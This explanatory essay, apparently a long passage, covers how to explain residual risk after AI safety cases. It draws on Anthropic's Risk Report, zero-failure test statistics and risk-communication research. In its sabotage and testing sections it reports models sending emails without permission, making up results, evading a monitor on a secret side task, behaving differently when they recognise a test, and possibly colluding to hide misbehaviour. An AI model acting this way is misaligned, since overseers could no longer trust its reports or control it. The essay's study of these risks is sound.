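# Explaining to the Public What Risk Remains After an AI Safety Case

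## What an AI safety case says and what risk it leaves

An AI safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an AI system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Developers write safety cases for people making decisions, such as whether to release a new model. No safety case shows that the risk is zero. Most people who live with the remaining risk will never read the argument and will instead see a summary, a headline or a few words in a table.

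Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, includes one such table near the front of its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses four kinds of catastrophic risk from the company's own systems. The last row gives an overall rating for each kind.

| Risk | What Anthropic has in mind | Overall rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
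| Automated research and development | Models speed up technical fields so much that they upset the balance of power, or AI systems with dangerous goals cause catastrophic harm | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Moderately resourced groups create weapons far more damaging than past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

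A reader without training can learn from this that the company worries about four particular dangers, thinks none of them likely at present, and is least sure about new weapons. Other rows list the safeguards in place and the models the company examined, chiefly Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time.

The ratings give no probability or time period, so "very low" could mean one chance in a thousand or one in a billion, this year or over the life of the model. The words "not negligible" distinguish the sabotage rating from the one for automated research, but the table doesn't show how much the two risks differ. The ratings also cover only catastrophic risks, a term Anthropic uses for the most severe harms, such as existential threats. Anthropic deals with child safety, self-harm and users' delusions in other work, so a parent can't use a "very low" rating to judge whether a chatbot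 is safe for a child.

Directly below the table, Anthropic condenses the four ratings further, stating that risks are "low" for each, and adds that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". It repeats this eighty pages later, but acknowledges that its own progress may be speeding up other developers who lack comparable safeguards, an effect it finds difficult to analyse. The summary at the front does not include this caveat.

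### Tests, reports and the risk that remains

An evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. The glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers tests before and after release, and tests of a system's weaknesses as well as its abilities. Developers report the results in a system card, a document published with a new model. Anthropic's system cards focus on what a model can do. Its Risk Report, due every three to six months, also assesses safeguards, covers models that the company runs only internally, and gives an overall rating. A system card may therefore show that a model has extensive knowledge of biology without showing how likely anyone is to be harmed.

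In a safety case, the developer must argue from test results to a conclusion about safety. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, insist that the developer show the system is safe enough, not just that they followed a standard or used the best available tests. The developer bears the burden of proof, and a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. The sabotage section of the Risk Report follows this pattern, with four numbered claims, evidence for each, and eight routes by which sabotage might lead to catastrophe.

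Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after all safeguards are in place, including risk that nobody has identified. *Acceptable Misalignment* (Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) takes the concept from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose framework for managing AI risk defines it as the risk that remains after risk treatment. The paper compares it to the risk in a playground, where builders can lower the climbing frames and soften the ground, but children will still fall. Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

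The unidentified part of residual risk is the hardest to convey, because no one can put it in a table. Anthropic's February table lists, among its safeguards, filters that check conversations for help with weapons as they happen. Readers in February could not have allowed for a gap in those filters that the company disclosed later. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where Anthropic gathers human feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people had that access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

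### The parts of a safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three building blocks of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Buhl and colleagues add scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds, including the author's assumptions.

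Suppose a school wants pupils aged 11 to 16 to use a homework chatbot, and the staff fear that it might give a distressed child instructions for self-harm. The supplier claims that the risk of this harm is acceptably low when pupils use the chatbot for homework in class. As evidence, it reports that its testers typed 2,000 requests for such instructions and the chatbot complied with three. The supplier argues that these requests resemble what a distressed pupil would write, so failures in class should be about as rare. It also argues that a teacher can step in, because the teacher receives an alert whenever the subject comes up. It assumes that pupils write in English, that the alert works, and that the company that owns the underlying model leaves it unchanged. The scope is limited to school tablets used during lessons with a teacher in the room.

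Each part leaves some risk behind:

- The three failures are 0.15 per cent of the test requests, which is not a share of pupils or of conversations.
- Adults wrote the requests, and a twelve-year-old may put things differently.
- The underlying model may change. Lee and colleagues warn that many AI applications depend on another company's model, whose owner can update it without notice, so that the system in use is no longer the one that passed the tests.
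- A pupil who logs in at home at night is outside the scope, although the chatbot works there just as well.
- Some harms may have occurred to nobody, and so no one tested for them.

A poster with the words "safe for schools" would carry over the claim and drop all of this.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a case with the same parts for a powerful general-purpose model that anyone with a free account can use. The claim is that the model has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried. The evidence includes evaluations, reports from outside testers who attacked the system, and a forecast of how later improvements might add to the model's abilities. The case assumes a safety margin for, among other things, a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around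 the model. Once that margin is used up, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and don't vouch that it is sufficient.

### From nuclear plants to AI developers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Firms in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally shown that they were safe by following design rules. According to Buhl and colleagues, critics objected after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s that these rules did not push firms to assess the safety of their own systems thoroughly. Safety cases made firms responsible for that assessment. The practice later spread to defence, aerospace, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

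AI developers had no settled design rules. Lee and colleagues point out that nobody engineers the abilities of a large model line by line, and that developers discover many of them only after training. Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases partly because a developer can use whatever evidence suits the system, and partly because writing out the reasoning exposes its gaps. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind included them in their safety frameworks, their company-wide policies for managing severe risks. Future obligations were also a motive. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for requirements that the company's own policy might later impose.

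Some safety engineers doubt that what AI developers call a safety case follows the established method. Feakins and colleagues object that developers tend to write the case after building the model, and then argue that it is safe because they found no problems. An aircraft, they say, is safe because of the decisions its engineers made throughout its design, not because it stayed in the air during tests. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document is a formality that confirms a conclusion. Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work even in the older industries, though most practitioners consider them effective.

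### How large, how well known, how acceptable

Public summaries often merge how large the risk is, how strong the evidence for that estimate is, and whether the risk is acceptable. In the school example, the three failures in 2,000 requests give an estimate of the risk's size. The evidence for that estimate is weaker if adults don't write the way children do. Whether a school may take this chance with other people's children is a question of acceptability, which more testing would not settle.

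The size of a risk depends on both the probability of a harm and its severity. One way to combine them is to multiply each harm's probability by its severity and add up the results, which Anthropic calls expected damages. An event that would kill exactly 1,000 people and has a yearly chance of one in ten million has expected damages of 0.0001 deaths a year, or an average of one death every 10,000 years. A yearly chance of one in 10,000 that a single person dies gives the same figure, though many people would not regard the two as the same risk. Anthropic makes rough estimates of this kind for some dangers when it decides which to prioritise, and reasons informally about others.

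Verbal risk ratings easily lose precision when people repeat them. The Axios article *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) described the sabotage risk as "low, but not negligible", omitting the word "very" from Anthropic's rating. Anthropic evidently distinguishes between "very low" and "low", because in August it raised its rating of a closely related risk from the first to the second, as The Next Web reported.

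The size of a risk is separate from the strength of the evidence about it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section on automated research as Anthropic first issued it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It agreed because of other information, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. In a separate review of the sabotage argument, METR also accepted the rating of "very low but not negligible", but judged several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments.

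The table shows none of this. Only the rating for new weapons, "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", indicates how much is known. A reader could reasonably infer that the other three ratings rest on firm evidence, but METR's reviews suggest that two of them do not.

A low risk rating does not make a risk acceptable either. Van Lier and colleagues argue that a frequent failure may be tolerable if people can easily repair the damage, while a small chance of irreversible catastrophe may not be. Acceptability also depends on who bears the risk, who has the power to accept it, and who can obtain protection or redress. People sometimes put up with a technology only because they lack information or alternatives, and that does not make the risk ethically acceptable. Neither NIST's framework nor the AI Act settles what "acceptable" means. Anthropic's "societal cost-benefit test" is therefore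 a value judgement, and the company has a stake in the result because the benefits it counts depend on its remaining a leading developer.

### Who the publics are and what they can decide

Few people normally read a safety case. In the process Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes it, an independent reviewer checks it, and a board or a regulator decides. According to *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), earlier research on communicating the risks and benefits of AI was aimed mainly at technical audiences and relied on detailed reports. But under NIST's framework, as van Lier and colleagues describe it, residual risk also reaches users and affected communities, and organisations should communicate it.

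These readers face different decisions. Someone who uses a chatbot can choose which tasks to give it and which answers to check, and the scope of the safety case helps more with those choices than an overall rating does. Parents decide whether a child may use a chatbot, from what age, and whether alone. Workers often have no say in which system their employer chooses, but they can ask for a human check on its output, report failures or go to a union.

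Anthropic's report assesses two kinds of risk. What it calls marginal risk is the risk that the company's systems add to what other developers' systems already pose. What it calls absolute risk is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Marginal risk may matter most to a customer comparing two companies, but a voter thinking about the whole industry needs to know the absolute risk when deciding which rules and candidates to support.

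People whom an AI system could harm may never use it themselves. They might be patients of a hospital that relies on AI-written software, or families living beside a chemical plant that an attacker could target. They cannot opt out by closing an account. With a clear explanation of the residual risk, they could press for stronger safeguards, an emergency plan or a right to compensation, or oppose the system's use altogether.

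They all have to decide how much to trust what they are told. In its material on the safety of autonomous systems, the University of York links trust to credible evidence and to understanding the technology's limits.

Informed trust rises and falls with the strength of the safety evidence. A parent with informed trust in the school's chatbot would grow warier on learning that the supplier had switched to a new model without repeating the tests. Manufactured trust is trust that presentation alone has raised. The parent's trust would be manufactured if it rose because a friendlier leaflet made the chatbot seem safer, without any change in the test results.

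## Working out what the tests support

A safety case may contain hundreds of test results, but some steps in its argument rest on expert opinion, and others on assumptions that nobody has checked. Anyone explaining the remaining risk to the public first needs to find out what each step rests on. One way is to draw an expert model, a diagram of the causes, safeguards and outcomes that specialists consider relevant to a risk.

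### Drawing the chain from cause to harm

The team drawing the model picks one harm and works backwards through the events that would have to come before it. It then places each safeguard where it should break the chain. Feakins and colleagues sketch such a chain for knowledge of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An AI model picks up the knowledge from its training data, which is too vast for the developer to remove every relevant passage, so the developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Some requests still get through, so the developer trains it further to reduce their number. Whoever is responsible for the risk must decide whether to accept what is left, along with any side effects. Training on human feedback, for example, can make a model more inclined to flatter its users.

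The team then marks each link in the chain as measured, judged or assumed. A link is measured if someone has tested or counted the thing itself, judged if specialists have inferred it from indirect evidence, and assumed if the argument depends on it but nobody has checked it. Some figures are judgements, because experts can put numbers on their opinions. A measured result also becomes a judgement when the team applies it to conditions that differ from those of the test.

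### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

The sabotage section of Anthropic's February report deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which the company's staff used heavily for programming and research. For the harm to occur, the model would have to acquire a dangerous goal in training, hide it during safety tests, and act on it without staff or monitoring systems stopping it in time. Anthropic makes four claims about this sequence of events.

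Anthropic's first claim is that its training methods are unlikely to produce a model that pursues a dangerous goal consistently across many situations. This is mostly a judgement. A similar model, Claude Opus 4.5, had been in wide use without warning signs, and researchers who tried to create models with hidden goals found it difficult. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to score its training exercises from 0 to 100 for how far they might reward power-seeking, and no score was higher than 18. These scores are one model's opinion of Anthropic's training material rather than measurements.

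Anthropic's second claim is that its tests found no evidence of such a goal. The company looked for one in simulated scenarios, in monitored use and in the model's internal workings. It did find lesser problems. The model occasionally sent emails without permission to complete a task, and sometimes made up results when a tool failed. Anthropic attributes most of this to eagerness to finish the job. Concluding from these tests that the model has no dangerous goal takes further judgement, and the company does so with "high but not perfect confidence".

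That judgement depends on the third claim, that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide a dangerous goal from the tests. In one test, researchers told the model to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it succeeded 18 per cent of the time. Anthropic has also planted unwanted behaviour in older models to see whether its auditing methods would find it. An automated audit detected seven of ten planted quirks. In a later exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared the two harmless ones. Both audit results are measurements of weaker models, and Anthropic had not fully repeated the exercises with its most capable ones, so applying the results to Opus 4.6 requires judgement.

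The last claim is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason without leaving visible traces and to carry out long, complex plans. The claim rests on both tests and staff opinion, and Anthropic uses it to argue that fairly modest monitoring is enough. The company had tested some of its automatic monitors, but not the whole process from an alert to a response.

Anthropic rates the chance of a consistent dangerous goal as "very low" based on its claims about training, test results and concealment together, and does not think each would be enough alone. Its case is weaker for goals that might appear only in unusual situations, and there it relies more on the safeguards. The claims also share some of their support. If the model were much more capable than it appeared in tests, it might be better at both hiding a goal and evading the monitors, which would weaken two parts of the argument at once.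 A public statement that "tests found no dangerous goals" would be accurate, but the "very low" rating also depends on several judgements.

### Three hundred attempts without a success

In an invented example, a company runs a public chatbot and wants to know the risk that somebody will use it to help poison another person. The company has trained the model to refuse requests for such help and added a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. An attempt succeeds when the user gets the prohibited help.

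| Link in the chain | What the company knows | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| People try to get help with poisoning | About 100,000 attempts a month, estimated from a sample of conversations | Judged |
| The model helps instead of refusing | No successes in 300 test attempts with the filter off | Measured |
| The filter misses the answer | It missed 1 in 10 harmful answers in a separate test | Measured in the test, assumed for real attempts |
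| The user is able to act on the answer | Toxicologists think that few people could | Judged |
| Nobody intervenes | A shop or a relative might notice | Assumed |

The 300 failures count strongly against a success rate above 1 per cent but hardly at all against a rate of 0.1 per cent, so they do not show that the rate is zero. Suppose that every attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. Each attempt then has a 1 − *p* chance of failing, and the chance that all 300 fail is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, all 300 would fail about 5 per cent of the time. If it were 0.1 per cent, they would all fail 74 per cent of the time.

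Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the rate that would produce such a clean result only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives 300 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so 300*p* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/300, or 1 per cent. The exact answer is 0.99 per cent.

The same steps give 3/*n* for any *n* attempts without a success, provided that *n* is above about 30. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths.

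The 1 per cent figure is a 95 per cent upper bound. If testers repeated the tests many times, bounds calculated this way would be at or above the true rate at least 95 times in 100. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that this chatbot's rate is below 1 per cent, because that chance also depends on what the company knew beforehand.

With 100,000 real attempts a month, a success rate of 1 per cent would mean 1,000 successes before the filter acts. That number is consistent with the test results, but it is not a prediction. An analyst who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would expect about 330 successes. An analyst who used another standard starting point, which gives more weight to rates near zero and near 100 per cent, would expect about 170. According to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, using 95 per cent upper bounds to be cautious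 may backfire when the bounds are put into further calculations. The paper recommends using all the available information and stating the full uncertainty.

More tests would lower the bound, but slowly. The company would need 30,000 attempts without a success to bring it down from 1,000 successes a month to ten. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same mathematics to eight public sets of test prompts. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 per cent at this standard, but the largest has only 2,100, far too few to rule out a rate of one in 10,000. A clean result from one of these sets can therefore support a claim that failure is uncommon, but not that it is extremely rare. Outsiders can seldom do the calculation themselves. In a preliminary review of nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that included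 exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

### How much the filter adds

The 1,000 successes fall to 100 if the filter misses one in ten of the harmful answers that reach it, and to 500 if it misses half. The result depends on the filter's miss rate for answers that have already got past the model's refusals. The 300 attempts could not measure this rate because none of them got past the refusals.

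The company's figure of one in ten comes from a separate test, in which it gave the filter a collection of harmful answers. Real harmful answers that reach the filter may be harder to catch. If a request is so unusual that the model doesn't detect the danger, the filter may miss it in the answer too. To find out, the company would have to collect requests that get past the refusals and test the filter on the answers.

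The gap between 100 and 500 arises because when one safeguard fails, another is more likely to fail too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the extreme example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always failed together, in which case nine of them would add no protection. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI safe with seven conditions in which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share weaknesses, though with notable variation. Their analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't give a miss rate for any particular pair of safeguards.

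*International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests several independent layers of defence, but independence is hard to achieve when the layers use the same technology. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that if one AI model writes software and related models review and test it, all of them may overlook the same flaws. Anthropic used Claude models to score and monitor other Claude models, and considered whether the models might cooperate to hide bad behaviour. It thought this unlikely, partly because staff had spent tens of hours reading transcripts in key settings and found few important misses. However, they had read only a handful of transcripts from the test with the secret side task. Models with the same blind spots could also miss a problem without trying to hide it.

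Multiplying cautious figures creates the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their pessimism. If the filter's one in ten were also an upper bound, the estimate of 100 successes would be based on both safeguards being near their worst. Dependence between the safeguards could make the same figure too low, and the two errors won't necessarily cancel out.

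### What the 1 per cent bound assumes

The bound holds only if the 300 attempts are independent and resemble real ones. Testers often write a few basic requests and reword them, so the results come in clusters. Suppose the 300 attempts are 30 requests with ten versions each, and results within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction divides 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, which makes the test equivalent to about 158 independent attempts. The bound then rises to about 1.9 per cent, or 1,900 successes a month. Kaur cautions that this correction is only an approximation.

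People who learn from each failure break the assumption more seriously. If an expert makes 100 attempts and adapts each one to the last answer, Kaur counts them as one trial. If three experts did all the testing this way, the company has three trials. The rule of three doesn't work for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the chance that a whole campaign by such an expert would succeed. Multiplying that figure by the number of individual attempts would make no sense.

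Attackers can also copy each other. If one finds a method that works, thousands of others may use it, and the success rate may jump within days. An average success rate measured before then can't be used to predict the jump.

Adaptive testing can still be very informative. Kaur imagines a campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of acceptable ones. If such a campaign failed, it would provide as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 fixed prompts without a harmful answer, if the prompts were meant to detect a failure rate of one in 1,000. The figures are illustrative, and developers would have to measure how well their own campaigns distinguish dangerous models from acceptable ones.

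Little is known about whether test attempts resemble real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times more similar to one another than to the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. The company in the example should therefore say it is assuming that its testers resemble real poisoners.

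### Other limits to put in a public summary

Testers may not try hard enough to draw out what a model can do. Medical researchers have a similar problem when a drug seems to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. Anthropic reported two examples in February. One test examined whether Opus 4.6 could misbehave so rarely that testing would never reveal it. Anthropic had no confidence in the results because it had drawn out so little of the model's ability. In the other test, the model had to make code run faster. It achieved a 427-fold speedup with a new set of supporting tools, more than double its result in the standard set-up. A public summary based only on the standard result would have understated what the model could do.

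Developers can check whether their methods would reveal a dangerous ability by using them on a model known to have it. If testers can't draw out the ability there, then failing to find it in a new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such reference models, but that almost none publish the results.

Some models also recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic described this as the biggest challenge for its assessments of whether a model has harmful goals. Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned openly about whether it was in a test, and this moderately affected its behaviour, mainly its willingness to go along with harmful requests. Anthropic made its scenarios more realistic, studied real use, and ran most of its important tests both with and without suppressing the internal signals linked to suspicion of being tested. It judged that the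 problem was under control for now but would remain a significant challenge. If the chatbot in the invented example refused more often because it recognised the testers, the 1 per cent bound would be too low.

A test can become too easy to measure further progress. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability that they no longer helped to rule out a dangerous level of ability. Anthropic instead relied mainly on the judgment of 16 employees it surveyed. None of them thought the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic called its conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model".

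Conditions can change after the tests. In February, Claude did not commonly run any critical part of Anthropic's safety research without frequent human participation and review. Anthropic counted this as a weak protection against sabotage and expected it to weaken further as it automated more of the work. The risk could therefore grow even if the model stayed the same. Safeguards may also cover less than people think. For example, weapons filters did not run on some of Anthropic's traffic until April 2026. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite test can rule out an attacker who waits until a system has passed before interfering with it.

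Finally, nobody can test for a hazard they haven't thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations don't list possible misuses systematically. Even a developer with a long list can be surprised. Vending-Bench 2, a test that wasn't designed to look for harmful goals, revealed mildly concerning behaviour in Opus 4.6 that Anthropic would not have expected based on its main safety tests.

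### Whether safety cases create false assurance

Some AI safety researchers think that safety cases encourage unjustified confidence. Feakins and colleagues discuss two versions of this objection. Greenblatt argues that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence instead. Bowen and colleagues worry that once a developer has one compelling case, "testing can stop". Someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe may well look for evidence in favour and give less attention to the rest.

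Feakins and colleagues, who share the worry about "paper safety", reply that a proper safety case requires developers to gather evidence from the start of development until they retire the system. They add that writing out each step helps developers notice what is missing. Their own review supports this. In one published framework for cyberattack risks, they found a claim that a system posed no risk of new kinds of attack, with evidence attached but no argument connecting the two. They could identify the gap because the framework laid out the claim and its evidence separately.

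Anthropic's sabotage section also includes the failed test of rare misbehaviour, the incomplete testing of the monitors and the weaker case about goals that appear only in unusual situations. Outside reviewers could challenge particular claims because the company had set them out one by one. But people who read only the summary table see the assurance without these reasons for doubt.

Explicit arguments also make weak steps much easier to spot than missing hazards. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that a safety case may leave out important risks. A reader can check every step in the poisoning example without noticing that the company never considered, say, whether the chatbot gives dangerous first-aid advice to someone who has swallowed poison by accident.

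### What the poisoning example supports

The tests show that:

- Testers made 300 attempts to get prohibited help from one version of the model, and none succeeded.
- If real attempts are independent and resemble the test attempts, a success rate above about 1 per cent would be hard to reconcile with this result.
- The filter caught nine in ten harmful answers in a separate test.

The tests do not show the following, though further work could tell the company more:

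- How often real attempts succeed. The bound allows for up to 1,000 successes in 100,000 attempts a month before the filter acts.
- How well the filter handles answers that have got past the refusals. Of those 1,000 successes, 100 would remain if it missed one in ten and 500 if it missed half.
- Whether the chatbot withstands persistent people who adapt their requests. The company could commission separate campaigns by skilled testers.
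- Whether the testers were good enough. They could try their methods on a model that is known to give this kind of help.
- Whether the model behaved differently because it recognised the test.
- Whether the results still apply after an update.
- How many people would be poisoned. Most users who get an answer may never act on it, or may fail if they do.

No number of tests can show that:

- The risk is zero. The upper bound shrinks with every clean result but never reaches zero.
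- Nobody will invent a new way to get the prohibited help.
- The company has thought of every way in which the chatbot could cause harm.
- The remaining risk is acceptable to the people who might be poisoned.

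## Finding out what people already believe

The poisoning example produced 14 points about what the company's tests do and do not show. A short public summary has room for only a few, and which ones to include depends on what readers already believe. Readers who know that tests can never prove a risk to be zero learn nothing from being told so. But if they assume that the company repeats all its tests after every update, a summary that leaves out updates could mislead them.

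A mental model is a person's picture of how a hazard arises and what controls it. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh developed a way of writing about risk that starts from these pictures. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues argue in *Our Mental Models Approach* (2001) that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but do not yet know. They complain that communicators usually ask technical experts what the public should hear, then pass the draft to colleagues who may know little about the audience. When readers miss the point, the communicators may blame them for being stupid or hysterical.

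### How the mental models approach works

Different accounts divide the work into four or five steps. The table separates out the coding of the interviews, which makes six.

| Step | What it yields | How many people it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert model | What specialists know that matters for the decision | A panel that covers the relevant disciplines and opposing views |
| Open interviews | The beliefs people hold, in their own words | About 10 to 15, for 30 to 90 minutes each |
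| Coding | A list of correct beliefs, gaps and errors, and of anything the experts left out | The research team |
| Questionnaire | How common each belief is | Several hundred or more |
| Draft | A message about the beliefs that matter most | Writers, specialists and some trial readers |
| Evaluation | Whether the message improves understanding and decisions | Often hundreds in each group |

The expert model is a diagram like the chain for the poisoning chatbot. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin, in *Informing public perceptions about climate change* (2017), recommend including experts who disagree when the subject is contested, and promising them confidentiality so that they can disagree with their institutions. An expert model of an AI system should therefore draw on people outside the company that built it. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff, in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating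 With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), advise asking the audience about their goals and options before asking scientists for the facts.

The interviews begin with a question broad enough not to suggest an answer. Researchers studying beliefs about climate change started with "Tell me all about the issue of climate change." If an interviewer asked whether a chatbot's filter might miss something, the interviewee would learn from the question that the chatbot has a filter. After the opening question, the interviewer asks people to explain whatever they bring up, and stays neutral even when an answer is plainly wrong.

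Researchers usually stop after 10 to 15 interviews because further ones add few new ideas, but so few interviews can miss less common beliefs. If a share *p* of the audience holds a belief, and everyone who holds it would mention it, the chance that none of *n* randomly chosen interviewees mentions it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the same formula used for the 300 clean tests. Fifteen interviews will miss a belief held by one person in five only 3.5 per cent of the time, but will miss one held by one person in 20 about 46 per cent of the time. They also give a poor estimate of how common a belief is. If three out of 15 people mention it, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent.

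Next, the team codes the interviews by comparing each statement with the expert model. Suppose it has interviewed parents about the school's homework chatbot. A parent who says the company will have tried everything a child could type is mistaken about the tests. If hardly anyone mentions the alert that goes to the teacher, there is a gap in what parents know. Another parent might worry that a child who knows about the alert will stop asking anyone for help. If the supplier's diagram doesn't include that harm, the experts have something to learn. The article in Issues in Science and Technology describes a similar case from a study of food safety in Kenya, where experts had not realised that shoppers were avoiding disinfected poultry because they feared the disinfectant.

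The questionnaire then measures how many people hold each belief, using the interviewees' own wording. In the climate interviews, people seemed to think that anything good for the environment, such as recycling, would also limit climate change. A follow-up survey confirmed that people who endorsed real remedies also tended to endorse unrelated ones. Without the interviews, the researchers would probably not have thought to ask about this. A random sample of 400 people gives the share who hold a belief to within about five percentage points, and a sample of 1,000 gives it to within about three.

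Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) point out in *Development and Evaluation of Communications* that interviews and questionnaires usually reveal far more errors and gaps than a short message can address, so the writers have to set priorities. There is little point in correcting an error that affects nobody's judgement or actions. Members of the audience then read the draft aloud and say whatever they think as they read, and specialists check that the simpler wording is still accurate. Wong-Parodi and Bruine de Bruin would allow persuasion only where the recommended action benefits everyone, such as evacuating a flood zone. Whether a child should use a homework chatbot depends partly on the parents' values, so by this standard the supplier should inform the parents and let them decide.

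To evaluate a new message, researchers randomly assign people to read either it or a comparison text, which might be the best existing message, the most common one, or a text on an unrelated subject. The comparison determines what the trial can show. A new leaflet that outperforms an unrelated text is better than nothing, but may be no better than the old leaflet. A trial needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 60 per cent in the share of correct answers.

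### From radon interviews to new brochures

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground and can build up inside houses, where breathing it for years raises the risk of lung cancer. It was one of the first hazards the Carnegie Mellon researchers applied their approach to.

Their interviews showed that people thought of radon as a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic waste at the polluted sites that the US government cleans up under its Superfund programme. But half of any quantity of radon decays in under four days, and householders can usually solve the problem by keeping the gas out or venting it. Someone who believes that a contaminated house stays contaminated has little reason to test for radon, since a bad result would bring only worry and a lower selling price. A brochure that focused on lung cancer would not have helped that person.

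The researchers wrote new brochures to fill the gaps and correct the errors in people's mental models. They first compared the text of these brochures with that of seven existing ones. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, a review of tests of the approach, reports that the new brochures covered no more of the relevant content than the others but organised it better.

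Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, then tested three radon brochures on readers: two new ones and the official one from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The researchers randomly assigned undergraduates to read a brochure or do an unrelated task. Afterwards the students judged 58 statements, some of them common misconceptions, as "true", "maybe true", "don't know", "maybe false" or "false". These options separate confident mistakes from guesses. The students also answered seven multiple-choice questions about radon's health effects and how to detect and reduce it, recalled what they had read, and solved problems. The problems mattered because people can often remember a sentence without being able to use it.

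Readers of the new brochures knew more than readers of the official one and commented more favourably on their brochures. The review gives the direction of these differences but not their size. Two features of the test may have helped the new brochures. The researchers who wrote them also wrote the questions, and may have focused on the errors the brochures were meant to correct. The readers were also students, few of whom are likely to have owned a house.

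An earlier experiment for the EPA shows that which booklet works best can depend on how success is measured. *Communicating radon risk effectively* compared four experimental booklets with the agency's *Citizen's Guide* and a one-page fact sheet. The experimental booklets differed in whether they relied on numbers or words, and in whether they gave instructions or helped readers judge for themselves. The researchers measured how much people learned, whether their sense of the risk matched the radon level in their own home, and whether they felt they had enough information to decide. The fact sheet did poorly on all three measures, and no booklet was clearly best on every one. The booklets with numbers brought people's sense of the risk closer to their actual readings, while one without numbers raised quiz scores the most. The official guide and the more directive booklets reduced people's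 wish for further information.

An AI company could easily mistake that last result for success, but readers who want no more information may feel reassured without having understood the risk.

### How good the evidence for the approach is

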